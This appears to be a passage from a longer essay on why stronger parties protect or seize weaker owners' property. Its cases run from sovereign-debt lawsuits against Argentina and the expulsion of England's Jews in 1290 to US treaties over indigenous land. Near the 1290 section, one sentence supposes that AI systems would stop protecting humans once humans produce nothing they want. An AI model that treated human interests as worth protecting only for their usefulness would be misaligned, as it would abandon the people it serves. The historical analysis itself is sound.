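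Maurer concludes that Mexico more than fully compensated the oil companies. He compares the payments with the market value of what the companies lost, leaving aside the much larger sums they claimed for oil still in the ground. Historians long took the small sum as proof that Roosevelt had abandoned the companies, but Maurer thinks the companies maneuvered him into giving them more support than he had intended. If Maurer is right, owners could recover the value of their property without warships, although they did not get the property back.

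After the Second World War, Washington mostly used other kinds of pressure, such as threats to cut off aid. Maurer argues that presidents escaped the trap when investors gained access to insurance and arbitration and could pursue a foreign government without first winning over the State Department.

### Suing a government

After the Second World War the United States and several European countries began to make an exception to sovereign immunity for commercial activity. State-owned companies were trading across borders, and their immunity gave them an unfair advantage over private competitors. The United States wrote the exception into law in 1976 and Britain followed in 1978. Governments can also waive their immunity in a contract to get lenders to accept a lower return.

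American courts removed further obstacles over the next two decades. When Costa Rica defaulted, a bank named Allied refused the deal that other banks had accepted, and in 1985 it won in court. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that a government engages in commercial activity when it sells bonds on international markets. Investment funds then began to buy defaulted debt cheaply in order to sue for the full amount. An old New York rule barred people from buying a claim mainly to bring a lawsuit, but courts weakened it in the 1990s. Hedge funds, which had no power over the governments they sued but had some in New York, lobbied for a change in the law, and by 2004 little was left of the rule.

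A fund that pays 25 cents for a dollar of defaulted debt makes a 300 percent profit if it eventually collects the dollar. Before legal costs and lost interest, it breaks even if it wins one case in four. A pensioner who paid full price for the same bond usually cannot afford ten years of litigation, so much of the benefit of the courts goes to investors who buy after the default.

Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein (2018), in *Sovereign defaults in court*, searched more than 10,000 pages of court records to learn how often creditors sue. They found 158 disputes with 34 governments between 1976 and 2010, leaving out small savers and combining repeated suits by the same creditor. Creditors sued after about 5 percent of debt restructurings in the 1980s, and after 30 to 50 percent from 2000 onward. In the 2000s, the disputed claims averaged only 3.2 percent of the debt being restructured.

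| Outcome by the end of the study | Disputes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Settled out of court | 85 | 54% |
| Still pending | 26 | 16% |
| Court rejected the claim | 14 | 9% |
| Government paid the judgment in full | 10 | 6% |
| Unknown | 23 | 15% |

Nobody knows what the average plaintiff collects, because most settlements are secret. In the cases with reliable figures, Schumacher and colleagues found that plaintiffs who settled usually got more than creditors who had accepted the government's original offer. Some earned returns of 300 percent or more, while others earned nothing or lost money.

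Winning in court is easier than collecting, because immunity still protects much of what a government owns abroad. Litigants get around this by making it risky for the government to borrow, since they may be able to seize the new money or block payments to new lenders. From 2000 to 2010, Schumacher and colleagues counted 110 cases of a government facing such a lawsuit in a given year, and the government did not sell a bond abroad in any of them. At the rate for countries without debt trouble, governments would have sold bonds abroad in about 15 of those cases. Governments in court may have other problems that frighten lenders, but companies in the same countries kept borrowing abroad, so a general loss of confidence is a less likely explanation.

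### NML against Argentina

Argentina defaulted in 2001 and in 2005 offered its creditors new bonds worth much less than the old ones. Most accepted, but NML Capital, a subsidiary of the hedge fund Elliott, refused and sued on more than $600 million of bonds. It won judgments, which Argentina ignored.

Creditors then tried, mostly without success, to seize Argentine property, including central bank deposits, the presidential airplane and dinosaur fossils on exhibition in Europe. In 2012 Ghana detained an Argentine naval ship on their behalf, until an international tribunal ordered its release.

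NML had more success with a standard clause in its bonds that promised equal treatment with the government's other debts. A New York court ruled in December 2011 that Argentina was violating the clause by paying the holders of the new bonds but not NML. In 2012 it extended the order to anyone who helped with those payments, including the Bank of New York Mellon, which passed the money on to the bondholders. This let the court block the payments even though it could not force Argentina to pay NML.

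The Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal in June 2014, and the next month Argentina defaulted on the new bonds, although it had the money and wanted to pay. It settled only in 2016, after voters had elected Mauricio Macri, a president who wanted to borrow abroad again. The holdout creditors received more than $10 billion in all. Argentina settled because it wanted new loans, as Philip II had with the Genoese, but this time a court kept other lenders away.

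### YPF and the limits of a foreign court

In 2012 Argentina expropriated a majority stake in the oil company YPF from the Spanish firm Repsol. YPF's bylaws required anyone who took control to offer to buy out the other shareholders, but Argentina made no such offer. Petersen, one of those shareholders, had borrowed to buy its shares and relied on dividends to repay the loans. When the dividends stopped, it went bankrupt and sold most of its claim to Burford Capital, a firm that finances lawsuits for profit. Letters Blogatory's *Case of the day* puts Burford's share of any winnings from the claim at 70 percent.

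An appeals court ruled in 2018 that Argentina was not immune, and in 2023 Judge Loretta Preska ordered it to pay Petersen and another investor, Eton Park, $16.1 billion. On March 27, 2026, the appeals court threw out the award by two votes to one, as Bloomberg Law's *Argentina Gets $16 Billion US Judgment Tossed on Appeal (3)* (2026) reported. Although Argentina did not control the court, the judges had to apply Argentine law, and they concluded that its expropriation law ruled out a claim based on the bylaws.

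The same court refused in June to rehear the case. At the end of September the investors asked the Supreme Court to hear it, and the attorneys general of 15 American states and territories supported them, according to Perfil's *Juicio por YPF* (2026). Argentina filed its opposition on December 2. As of early December 2026, Argentina owes nothing under the judgment, and the Supreme Court has not said whether it will hear the appeal.

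Burford has also turned to arbitration. Many governments have signed treaties that let foreign investors bring claims before a private panel, often at ICSID, an arbitration center attached to the World Bank. The investor does not need its own government's help, so that government cannot trade the claim away. Perfil's *Argentina le pidió a la Corte de EE.UU. que no revise el* (2026) reports that Burford filed a $14.4 billion claim at ICSID in September, and that such cases usually take five to ten years. It also cites a count by the Transnational Institute, a research group, that investors won 86 percent of the decided ICSID cases against Argentina.

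A claimant who wins an award still has to collect it. In 2017 a panel ordered Argentina to pay for its expropriation of the airline Aerolíneas Argentinas. Nine years later Titan Consortium, the fund that owns the claim, has an American judgment for $390 million and permission to pursue Argentine assets, but Argentina still refuses to pay.

### Why outsiders step in

A protector needs both the power to hurt the taker and its own reason to use it. Britain had an interest in the canal in Egypt, and Roosevelt wanted to keep European navies out of the Caribbean. Burford wants a share of the award. New York judges are bound by their own law, and the city, which depends partly on finance, gains when lenders trust contracts signed there. Britain had the ships to act when Barings asked for help against Guatemala, but it didn't have enough reason to send them.

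A taker should therefore weight S, the cost of sanctions in the accounting rule, by the chance that sanctions will be imposed. The ruler who wanted the foreign merchants' warehouses would gain 20 by seizing them if no blockade followed, and a blockade would cost him 30. If he puts the chance of a blockade below two in three, its expected cost is less than 20 and he can expect to gain from the seizure. At 28 percent, the rate of supersanctions among defaulters before 1914, the expected cost is about 8.

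Governments that protect creditors can also withdraw that protection. The American government pressed Allied to settle with Costa Rica on the same terms as the other banks, although Allied had won in court. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States sponsored a UN Security Council resolution that shielded Iraqi assets from creditors. In 2010 Britain barred creditors from using its courts to sue poor countries that were receiving debt relief. The creditors' contracts had not changed, but Britain now cared more about making debt relief work than about enforcing them.

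## Merchants and moneylenders protected for the revenue they brought

A foreign merchant in a medieval port seldom had a navy or a foreign court to protect him. City walls were hard to storm, and his home town could rarely afford to send a fleet over a small cargo of cloth. But the local ruler could tax his trade, and would lose those taxes if he stayed away. For some owners, the ruler's potential loss of revenue was nearly all the protection they had. This lost revenue is R in the accounting rule for seizures.

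### Why one merchant's boycott fails

A ruler who wants to attract trade promises foreign merchants that their goods will be safe, but he can break the promise once they have unloaded. A merchant he robs can refuse to come back. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argued that this threat works while trade is small but fails as trade grows.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose n merchants bring a port yearly taxes of 10n − n²/20. Each new merchant adds less than the last because he takes more of his business from merchants already there. The hundredth adds almost nothing, so trade has reached its efficient level. With a discount factor of 0.9, the ruler values a tax of 1 a year, starting next year, at 9 today. Each merchant has goods worth 20 in port, and the ruler robs one merchant.

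| Who stays away afterwards | Yearly taxes lost | Value of that loss today | Goods seized |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim, in a port with 20 merchants | 8.05 | 72 | 20 |
| The victim, in a port with 100 merchants | 0.05 | 0.45 | 20 |
| All 100 merchants | 500 | 4,500 | 20 |

The ruler loses by robbing any of the merchants if there are 20 of them, but if there are 100 he gains unless the others leave too. If they all left, he would lose more than the 2,000 he could get by seizing everything in the port.

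A boycott of this kind is hard to keep up because an empty port makes the next merchant to arrive very valuable to the ruler, who can then credibly promise him safety. In the example, 78 merchants could return before the ruler would again gain by robbing one of them. With those merchants back, the ruler would be losing only about 24 a year, which he values at 218 today. He would still come out ahead if he had begun by taking goods worth 240 from a dozen merchants. Greif and colleagues concluded that merchants needed a guild that could order everyone to leave and punish members who went back.

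Greif later restated the model, with historical evidence, in a book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*. Around 1050 the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged Jewish traders from the Maghribi network a 10 percent tariff, although Islamic law set it at 5 percent. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he dropped the extra charge. The collective boycott clearly worked, though apparently without a formal guild, and it was a response to a higher tax rather than a confiscation.

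Other cases in the chapter show merchants attacking one another. In Boston, England, around 1241, a Flemish merchant accused an English trader of not repaying a loan. English merchants then broke into the Flemings' lodgings, beat them, slashed their cloth and stole their silver. Pisans attacked the Genoese quarter of Constantinople in 1162, and Venetians did the same in 1171. These attacks are good evidence that merchants needed protection, but they reveal little about how rulers weighed the gains from robbing them. They also suggest that foreigners would not have acted together without some organization.

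Harbord and von der Fehr (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, reworked the model and found that guilds needed the power to restrict membership but did not need to police their own boycotts. That makes guilds look more like cartels, as some economic historians already saw them. Greif objects in his chapter that powerful rulers were unlikely to have helped foreigners set up a cartel to bargain against them. But a ruler may welcome a cartel if he can take a share of its profits, and English kings had such an arrangement with Jewish moneylenders.

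### The English Crown and its Jewish lenders

The Church forbade Christians to lend at interest, but in most of Europe it did not apply this law to Jews. By 1200 Christian financiers in England had largely stopped lending against bonds and left the business to Jews, who numbered perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 in a population of about 4 million. Margolis, in *Evidence that the Majority of Medieval English Jews were not Moneylenders*, argues that only a handful of them lent money professionally. Those few could become very wealthy. Aaron of Lincoln, the richest, left about £100,000 when he died in 1186.

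In *The political economy of expulsion*, Koyama (2010) traces how the Crown protected, taxed and finally destroyed Jewish moneylending in England. In March 1190 attackers massacred the Jews of York, apparently to burn the records of their own debts. According to a chronicler, Richard I was furious at the insult to his authority and the loss to his treasury. In 1194 his government required Jewish lenders to register every loan and to keep the records in official chests, with the keys divided between two Christians and two Jews. A royal office, the Exchequer of the Jewry, heard disputes and could seize the land and goods of borrowers who did not pay, while Christian lenders had no comparable help.

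The chests also let royal clerks work out how much each lender had out on loan. The king could impose a tax called a tallage on the Jews whenever he liked, and when a lender died, he took a third of the estate. According to a law book attributed to the jurist Henry de Bracton, whatever a Jew acquired, he acquired for the king. The Crown thus helped English Jews collect their debts, but they had no title they could assert against it.

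In the 1230s a tallage on the Jews usually came to about £3,000, and Henry III allowed several years to pay it. Then he needed money for wars in France and for the pope's struggle with the emperor, and after 1237 Parliament refused him new taxes. In 1241 his officials counted every Jew over the age of 12, sealed the chests and listed the contents. They demanded £13,333. Aaron of York's share was £3,591, or about 215,000 days' pay for a farm laborer at the wages of 1300. In 1244, before the Jews had finished paying, the king demanded another £40,000. Historians now think he collected most of it.

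A rough calculation suggests that Henry may have gained from his two demands of the 1240s, although Koyama compares him to the man who killed the goose that laid the golden eggs. If he could have taken £3,000 every three years forever, or £1,000 a year, that income would have been worth £19,000 to him at a discount factor of 0.95. The two demands came to more than £53,000. The calculation leaves out fines and death duties, which would have made patience more attractive, but it still suggests a weakness in this kind of protection. A ruler has reason to spare people who will earn money for him, but the more they have already saved, the more he can gain by taking it all at once.

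To raise cash, lenders called in loans early and sold bonds cheaply to courtiers, who quickly took the land of borrowers who could not pay. Small landowners blamed the system that had made this possible. The Maghribi traders had been able to take their business to Tunisia, but Henry forbade the Jews to leave. When Elias of London fled with his own bonds, the king prosecuted him for carrying off royal property.

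During a civil war in the 1260s, rebels massacred Jews in several towns and destroyed the chests, and their leader, Simon de Montfort, canceled the debts of 60 men. After the war, Parliament repeatedly asked the Crown to ban Jewish lending. Edward I refused until 1275, when another tallage raised disappointingly little. He then outlawed new lending at interest by Jews in exchange for a tax of 6 shillings and 8 pence on every sack of exported wool. But other trades were often closed to Jews, and many went on lending.

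### The bargain of 1290

Edward returned from Gascony in 1289 owing £110,000 to the Riccardi, a firm of Italian bankers. He considered taxing the Jews again, but a tallage in 1287 had exhausted them. Only Parliament could grant what he needed, and it had little reason to believe he would suppress Jewish lending this time, because four years earlier he had openly considered making it legal again.

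On July 18, 1290, Edward I ordered all Jews to leave England by November 1. They could take their movable goods, but he seized their houses and about £20,000 in debts owed to them. He gave most of the houses to supporters and never collected most of the debts. Parliament granted him a tax assessed at £116,346, the largest single grant to any medieval English king and nearly forty times a typical tallage of the 1230s.

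No record survives of the exact terms between Edward and Parliament. Koyama argues that expulsion was the only promise Parliament would have believed, because Edward could not revive the taxation of Jewish lenders once they had gone. Koyama doubts some economists' earlier suggestion that Italian bankers made the Jews dispensable, since the Italians lent only to a small elite and Edward had no debts to Jewish lenders that he could escape by expelling them. Parliamentary taxes replaced Jewish lenders as a source of revenue. Many ordinary borrowers may still have wanted loans, but their demand did not protect the lenders, because the Crown had protected them for the revenue they brought.

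A king can normally keep an old source of revenue when he gains a new one, but in 1290 Edward had to choose, because ending Jewish lending was a condition of Parliament's grant. By then the Jews had little left for him to tax, so protecting them would have brought in little more revenue. The gain from expelling them included both the debts he seized and the grant, which was nearly six times as large. Usefulness protects an owner only while the stronger party wants the service and has no substitute it prefers. Humans would also lose this protection if they no longer produced anything that AI systems wanted.

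Other historians give more weight to religion. Robin Mundill, for example, thinks an illness in 1287 turned Edward toward God and shaped his policy. Koyama replies that religious hostility was too old to explain the timing, and that kings who merely wanted to be rid of the Jews would have let them go. The second point is weaker than it looks, because the king who kept them from leaving was Henry III, more than thirty years before Edward expelled them. Hostility may also help explain why Parliament would pay so much for an expulsion.

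From the mid-thirteenth century on, rulers across western Europe repeatedly expelled foreigners who lent at interest, even though most of them were Christians from northern Italy (Dorin 2015, *Banishing Usury*).

### Cold summers and attacks on Jews

On the morning of July 22, 1306, soldiers and bailiffs surrounded every Jewish home in France on the king's orders, according to *Jewish Communities, Conditional Toleration, and Rent-Seeking* (Johnson and Koyama 2019). The king expelled the Jews that year. In 1315 the Crown let them return on condition that they lend money and serve as its fiscal agents. Harvests then failed for several years. In 1320 rebels in the Shepherds' Crusade massacred Jews in many southern towns. The Crown tried to protect them but could not where its authority was weak.

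Anderson, Johnson and Koyama, in *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, tested whether bad harvests regularly had this effect. They matched 1,366 attacks and expulsions in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800 with growing-season temperatures that climate scientists had reconstructed from tree rings, ice cores and other records. They checked whether a city with a Jewish community was more likely to persecute it after five unusually cold years. Their main comparison allows for lasting differences between cities and for anything that affected all of Europe at once.

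In an average five-year period, a community had about a 2 percent chance of an attack or expulsion. At that rate, about one community in three would be attacked or expelled at least once in a century. After a five-year period that was a third of a degree Celsius colder than usual, the chance rose to between 3 and 3.5 percent. Temperatures in later years had no such effect, as one would expect if cold weather was the cause.

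The size of the effect is less certain. The estimate fell by about half when Anderson and colleagues left out the expulsions from Spain in 1492 and Portugal in 1497. When they used yearly data with the same controls, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

The effect of cold weather on the persecution of Jews was about twice as large in places with weak or recently formed states. A weak ruler who valued the Jews' taxes might still be unable to protect them from a hungry crowd, or he might rob them himself because he had no other way to cover a shortfall. Anderson and colleagues found no sign that legal limits on rulers or better protection of capital made Jews safer, so laws that secured other people's property evidently did not have to cover theirs.

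After about 1600 the link between cold weather and persecution disappeared. Anderson and colleagues think stronger states and better-connected grain markets were partly responsible, though for most of the period they lack the tax records to test the role of stronger states directly. Strong states could also do far more damage when they turned on a minority, as twentieth-century confiscations showed.

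### Services that are hard to copy or seize

Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, asks why some trading minorities lived in peace for centuries while others suffered repeated attacks. In his model, local people interact repeatedly with outsiders who can easily move elsewhere. If the outsiders compete with the locals, a strong local can attack them to take their property and get rid of rivals. But if they supply something that the locals need and cannot produce, he loses that supply when they leave.

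The service must also be hard to copy or seize. Locals can take over a minority's land, machines or money and eventually learn its crafts, but a network of trading partners overseas is much harder to take. From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslims had such an advantage in trade across the Indian Ocean, because the pilgrimage to Mecca brought together the world's largest textile market. Hindus could not enter the city, and a rival gathering on that scale would have cost far too much. The Italian traveler Ludovico di Verthema, who got in around 1503, was enslaved after people discovered he was a Christian. On overland routes, by contrast, Hindu merchants could divide the journey into short stages and build their own networks.

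Jha adds that locals need a share of the profits, or a rich minority becomes a tempting target in hard times. Any Muslim could follow the pilgrims' routes and start trading, so competition kept prices down for Hindu customers. The English lenders were badly placed in both respects. Much of their wealth consisted of bonds in chests that the king could open, and his officials limited how many lenders could settle in each town, which helped keep interest high.

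Indian ports were sometimes strikingly tolerant. In 1026 the Afghan ruler Mahmud of Ghazni sacked the Hindu temple town of Somnath and killed many of its people. In 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple nevertheless granted a Muslim trader from Hormuz land to settle in the neighboring port.

To see whether this was typical, Jha compared 59 medieval ports with other towns. About 10 percent of the ports had a Hindu-Muslim riot between 1850 and 1950, against roughly 40 percent of the others. After he allowed for geography and political history, the ports were still about 25 percentage points less likely to have had one, and they had around a fifth as many riots. They were also poorer and more religiously mixed than other towns, so one would normally expect more violence there.

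Muslim traders might have chosen places that were already peaceful. Jha therefore looked at towns that had become ports because the medieval coastline gave them a sheltered inlet. These results suggested that medieval ports had fewer riots, but many were too imprecise to be conclusive. He also found that ports whose harbors had silted up remained calmer, although there were only 13 of them. Ports of the colonial era were no calmer than other towns. Riots are an indirect measure of how secure property was, since a government can confiscate a shop without a riot.

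The peace lasted surprisingly long. European competition had ended Muslim dominance of the ocean trade by the early eighteenth century, but the old ports were still calmer in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and between 1950 and 1995 they had about half as many riots as similar towns. Jha thinks their residents had used the prosperous centuries to build ties that outlasted the original trade. In Surat, for example, the Bohras, a Muslim trading community, moved into lines of business that many Hindus avoided and paid for clinics that served everyone. In 2005, Muslim households in districts with an old port owned about as much as their neighbors, while those elsewhere in urban India owned less.

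The effects of a weaker group's usefulness can therefore outlast the value of its original service, if the group finds new services to offer and shares the gains. In the century before 1950, the ports where Muslim rule had been short were especially calm. Muslims there had been less able to count on a friendly government, so they had more reason to make themselves valuable to their neighbors.

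## Treaties over indigenous land and the power to break them

Indigenous nations in North America could not take their land elsewhere, as a merchant with partners overseas could take his trade away from a ruler who robbed him, and land was what the settlers wanted most. Still, English colonists and later the United States bought a great deal of land that they might have tried to seize. They also signed hundreds of treaties, many of which promised the owners that they could keep the rest, but by 1900 the owners had lost nearly all of it.

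### Why settlers bought land

In *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005), the law professor Stuart Banner argues that the early settlers were too weak to drive the Indian owners off. Seizing land would also have been bad policy while England and France were competing for the same nations' loyalty. The owners had reasons to sell, since they wanted allies and manufactured goods, and after epidemics had killed much of their population, many nations held more land than they could use. In a review of the book, the historian Eric Foner (2006) writes that one colonial land dealer complained in the 1760s that Indian owners had become such shrewd sellers that it was hard to buy from them without paying too much.

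Banner thinks most of the seventeenth-century sales were fair. In another review of *How the Indians Lost Their Land*, James Oberly (2006) notes that Banner also acknowledges fraudulent deeds, low prices, and sales by people who may have had no authority to sell.

After independence, the United States tried to acquire indigenous land without buying it, declaring that nations that had sided with Britain had forfeited theirs. This threatened to bring endless war, and by 1786 the Haudenosaunee, Cherokee, Shawnee and others had formed an alliance. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes how General Josiah Harmar's troops evicted settlers from treaty land, but more arrived. By the 1790s the government had gone back to buying land. Thomas Jefferson wrote in a 1792 letter that a war to protect a few intruders would cost taxpayers a thousand times what the intruders' settlements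 were worth. He preferred to send soldiers against them.

Indigenous nations' position weakened after the War of 1812. They could no longer play foreign powers against each other, and settlers began to outnumber them in one region after another. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's account of Plains treaties calls what followed a buyer's market, in which poor nations under pressure from settlers rarely had a choice but to sell.

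Banner writes that Americans acquired much more land by purchase than by conquest. Foner objects that Banner gives no figures, and that many purchases followed a military defeat. The army's victory at Fallen Timbers in 1794 led to a treaty in which the losers sold most of Ohio. Andrew Jackson defeated the Creeks in 1814 and then imposed a treaty that took much of Georgia and Alabama. Foner is right that a sale on these terms was a conquest. But Banner's evidence still matters, because a government that could have taken land without loss would have had little reason to pay for it.

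### Raid or trade

The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney published a model of this choice in 1994. According to The American Conservative's summary, two groups with rival claims weigh the losses and effort of fighting against those of negotiating. Fighting is easier when one side has better weapons, and bargaining is easier when a nation's boundaries are clear and its neighbors recognize them.

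A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. A valley is worth 100 to whoever holds it. The settlers have an even chance of winning a war that would cost them 20, so fighting is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to them. They would do better to buy the valley at any price below 70. The indigenous nation has the same even chance, and war would cost it 10, so fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to it. It would do better to sell at any price above 40.

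| | Settlers' chance of winning | Settlers' cost of war | Nation's cost of war | Prices both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even match | 50% | 20 | 10 | 40 to 70 |
| Settlers stronger | 90% | 5 | 10 | 0 to 15 |
| Army fights at taxpayers' expense | 90% | 0 | 10 | 0 to 10 |

The chance of winning determines the price, but the width of the price range is always the two sides' combined cost of war, which is 30, then 15, then 10. Negotiating also costs money, since it requires interpreters, surveys and long councils. If it costs 12 in all, the two sides can make a deal in the first two cases but will fight in the third, because war would cost them less than negotiating.

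Anderson and McChesney thought the American West came to resemble the third case. Before the Mexican War of 1846 to 1848, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or call out a local militia. Afterward, a standing army took over the fighting, and taxpayers elsewhere paid for it. Birzer (2017) reports in *Terry Anderson's Sovereign Nations or Reservations* that Anderson argued war also advanced officers' careers and increased military officials' budgets.

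The counts of treaties and battles broadly fit this account. According to a summary of the data quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, and battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. *Raid or Trade?*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, puts the turning point at about 1830. Anderson estimated that the Mexican War raised the number of battles by almost 11 a year, and the Civil War by about 25.

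But these wars did more than enlarge the army. The Mexican War gave the United States a claim to California and the Southwest, and gold and railroads soon brought settlers into the territory of many more nations. The telegraph also helped the army coordinate attacks. The army's list of *Named Campaigns* fits the second jump better than the first. Nine of its 14 Indian campaigns began in 1867 or later, while the only fighting it lists between the Mexican War and the Civil War is against the Seminoles in Florida. But the list leaves out a great deal of violence, including wars in Oregon. Congress ended treaty-making with Indian nations in 1871, so the comparison with treaties is not useful after that year.

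Counting every treaty as trade has a bigger problem. In the second row of the table, the nation sells a valley worth 100 for at most 15 because it would probably lose the valley anyway. Nobody fights, so the sale appears in the data as a peaceful exchange.

### How the terms worsened

In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential in the 1820s*, the political scientist Arthur Spirling (2014) explains that he collected about 600 agreements made between 1784 and 1911 and used software to compare their wording. He then placed each one on a scale from mild to harsh terms, using well-known examples as a guide.

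Spirling examined whether a reform in 1871 changed the terms of treaties with indigenous nations. Until then the president had negotiated treaties and the Senate had ratified them, but afterwards the House of Representatives also had a say. He found that the terms changed little in 1871 and had turned harsher in the 1820s, when the United States was becoming much stronger than the nations it dealt with. He concluded that when one side is overwhelmingly powerful, the rules it uses to make agreements hardly affect what the weaker side gets.

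The scale measures wording, so it misses promises that the government never kept. The timing alone can't prove that power was the cause, since demand for cotton land was also rising in the 1820s. But a separate study of prices also suggests that power mattered. Wood (1992) concluded in *The elasticity of force* that the government used its military superiority to pay less for land.

Spirling's finding and the counts of battles together suggest that treaty terms worsened in the 1820s, but battles became common only a decade or two later. In the model, a shift in the odds of winning first lowers the price paid for land. War becomes common only when those who choose it lose so little by fighting that negotiating is not worthwhile even at a low price.

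Settlers could also weaken a nation's bargaining position before negotiations began. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020) extends Anderson and McChesney's approach to include such tactics. Suppose settlers drive the game out of the valley, so that the land is worth only 40 to the nation. The nation still has an even chance of winning a fight, but it would now accept any price above 10.

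Squatters applied this kind of pressure all along the frontier. Settling on unsold land was illegal, and from 1807 the army was authorized to remove squatters, but it rarely did. As their numbers grew they gained votes, and in 1841 Congress gave them the first right to buy the land they had occupied, up to 160 acres each, at the minimum price. County records from 1790 to 1871 show that an indigenous nation was more likely to give up land in a given decade if settlers had moved into a neighboring county, even in small numbers, so each sale tended to endanger the land next to it.

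In California, more than 100 nations signed 18 treaties in 1851. They gave up about 66.5 million acres and were to keep about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost the land without compensation. California's Senator Weller explained that some of the reservations contained minerals, and that once miners wanted them, "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders."

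### A single lawful buyer

Preemption is a government's exclusive right to buy indigenous land. Britain claimed it in the Royal Proclamation of 1763, which barred private purchases and required the Crown to buy at public meetings. The United States adopted the same rule in 1790. A settler could still pay an indigenous nation for a farm, but he could not register the deed or borrow against the land.

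The rule protected the owners from land companies that bought by fraud, according to an essay from the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank. But it also took away competing offers. Suppose a nation would sell a tract for anything above 10, and two speculators would pay up to 50 and 60. If both can bid, the price will reach about 50. If the government is the only lawful buyer, it can buy the tract for 11.

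Banner regards the change of 1763 as the great mistake. When settlers bought directly from the nations, their deeds were valid only if the nations had owned the land, so settlers had reason to defend the nations' title. Once they got their land from the government, they no longer had that reason. Oberly notes that Banner also thinks settler population growth would have put pressure on the nations under any law. That makes it hard to say how much more land the nations would have kept under private sales.

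The Supreme Court then reduced what the nations owned. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), it held that Georgia could grant land to speculators while a nation still lived on it. It went further in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), a dispute between a side that had bought land from the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations in 1773 and 1775 and a side that had bought from the federal government in 1818. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that the nations had been in rightful possession but ruled that they could not sell to private buyers.

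Marshall, in *Johnson & Graham v. M'Intosh*, reasoned that European discovery gave the discovering government ultimate ownership of the soil, which later passed to the United States. The indigenous nations kept a right of occupancy, so they could live on and use the land until the government bought them out. Marshall acknowledged that this rule came from the settlers' law, writing that title to lands depends "entirely on the law of the nation in which they lie".

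Marshall also observed that almost every title in the old colonies went back to royal grants of land that indigenous people were still occupying. Ruling that those grants conveyed nothing would have cast doubt on settlers' property across the eastern states. The risk of making other owners insecure usually discourages a stronger party from taking property, but here it gave the court a reason to rule against the weaker owners.

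The decision did not force any nation to sell, but it meant that a nation under pressure had to deal with the same government that controlled the army and the courts. The University of Minnesota Law Library's *Johnson v. M'Intosh* confirms that the ruling is still good law.

### The Cherokee win in court

The Cherokee had farms, a written constitution and treaties with the United States. Around 1829 prospectors found gold on their land, and Georgia extended its own laws over Cherokee territory. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which let the president exchange land west of the Mississippi for Native nations' land in the East and provided $500,000 to move their people. Church groups and many members of Congress fought the bill, and the House passed it 102 to 97.

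The Cherokee sued Georgia, but in 1831 Chief Justice Marshall refused to hear their case because they were a "domestic dependent nation" and not a foreign state. Georgia had meanwhile imprisoned Samuel Worcester, a missionary, for living among the Cherokee without a state license. His appeal brought the dispute back to the Supreme Court, which ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land.

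Georgia ignored the ruling, kept Worcester in prison until he gave up his legal fight in 1833, and distributed Cherokee land to its own citizens by lottery. President Jackson, who wanted the Cherokee removed, did nothing to stop it. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed the Treaty of New Echota, which sold all the nation's eastern land for $5 million. The elected Cherokee government protested that the signers had no authority, but the Senate ratified the treaty. In 1838 soldiers rounded up about 16,000 people and sent them west. Historians commonly estimate that about 4,000 died.

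Legal and moral resistance (M in the accounting rule for seizures) was about as strong here as a powerless owner could hope for. The Supreme Court had ruled for the Cherokee, and nearly half the House had voted against removal. But the people who resisted did not command the troops, and their opposition hurt Jackson and Georgia's politicians too little to stop them. Jackson and the Georgians still wanted a signed treaty. *The dark side of efficiency* (Kades 2000) opens with Alexis de Tocqueville's bitter comment on such dealings: "It is impossible to destroy men with more respect for the laws of humanity."

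Nations whose land was less attractive did better. In Michigan, where the climate was harsher and fewer settlers wanted land, most indigenous people refused to move west, and only 651 of roughly 8,000 left. By 1850 about 6,000 were living on reservations or on land they had bought at public sales with payments for earlier cessions. Pressure on indigenous nations also usually eased during the depressions that followed financial panics. In both situations the gain from seizure (G) was lower.

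### Treaties that required consent

In 1868 the Lakota and their allies had just forced the army to abandon its forts along a trail through their hunting grounds. In the Treaty of Fort Laramie, the United States reserved for them a large territory that included the Black Hills. Under the treaty, no later sale of reservation land would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it.

An army expedition found gold in the Black Hills in 1874. The government offered to buy the hills for $6 million, but the Lakota refused. The government then stopped keeping miners out and ordered bands living away from the reservation to report to its agencies. When many did not, it sent troops, and in June 1876 Lakota and Cheyenne warriors killed George Custer and more than 200 of his men at the Little Bighorn. In August Congress voted to withhold food from the Lakota until they gave up the hills.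 Many depended on those rations because the buffalo were disappearing. Only about a tenth of the adult men signed the agreement that followed, but Congress enacted it in February 1877.

In 1871 the United States declared that it would no longer recognize any Native nation as a power with which it could make treaties. American Indian magazine's *1871* notes that the United States promised to honor the roughly 368 treaties already ratified, including the Fort Laramie treaty.

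The Kiowa, Comanche and Apache tested that promise in court. An 1867 treaty applied the same three-quarters rule to their reservation in what is now Oklahoma. In 1892 government negotiators obtained an agreement to divide part of the reservation into individual parcels and sell the remaining land, about 2 million acres, to the United States. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, argued that the negotiators had deceived the signers and collected too few signatures. Congress altered the agreement and made it law in 1900.

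In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break a treaty with an indigenous nation whenever it chose. The Court presumed that Congress had acted in good faith and declined to consider the evidence of fraud. Settlers had already moved onto the disputed land in 1901.

Both consent clauses failed in the same way, although the Lakota had won theirs after a successful war. Philip II of Spain settled with the Genoese because he would need their money again. The United States likewise needed indigenous nations as allies and trading partners in 1790, but by the 1870s it wanted little from them except their land. They had nothing else to withhold, so the government risked no future dealings by taking the land.

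### What the takings cost the United States

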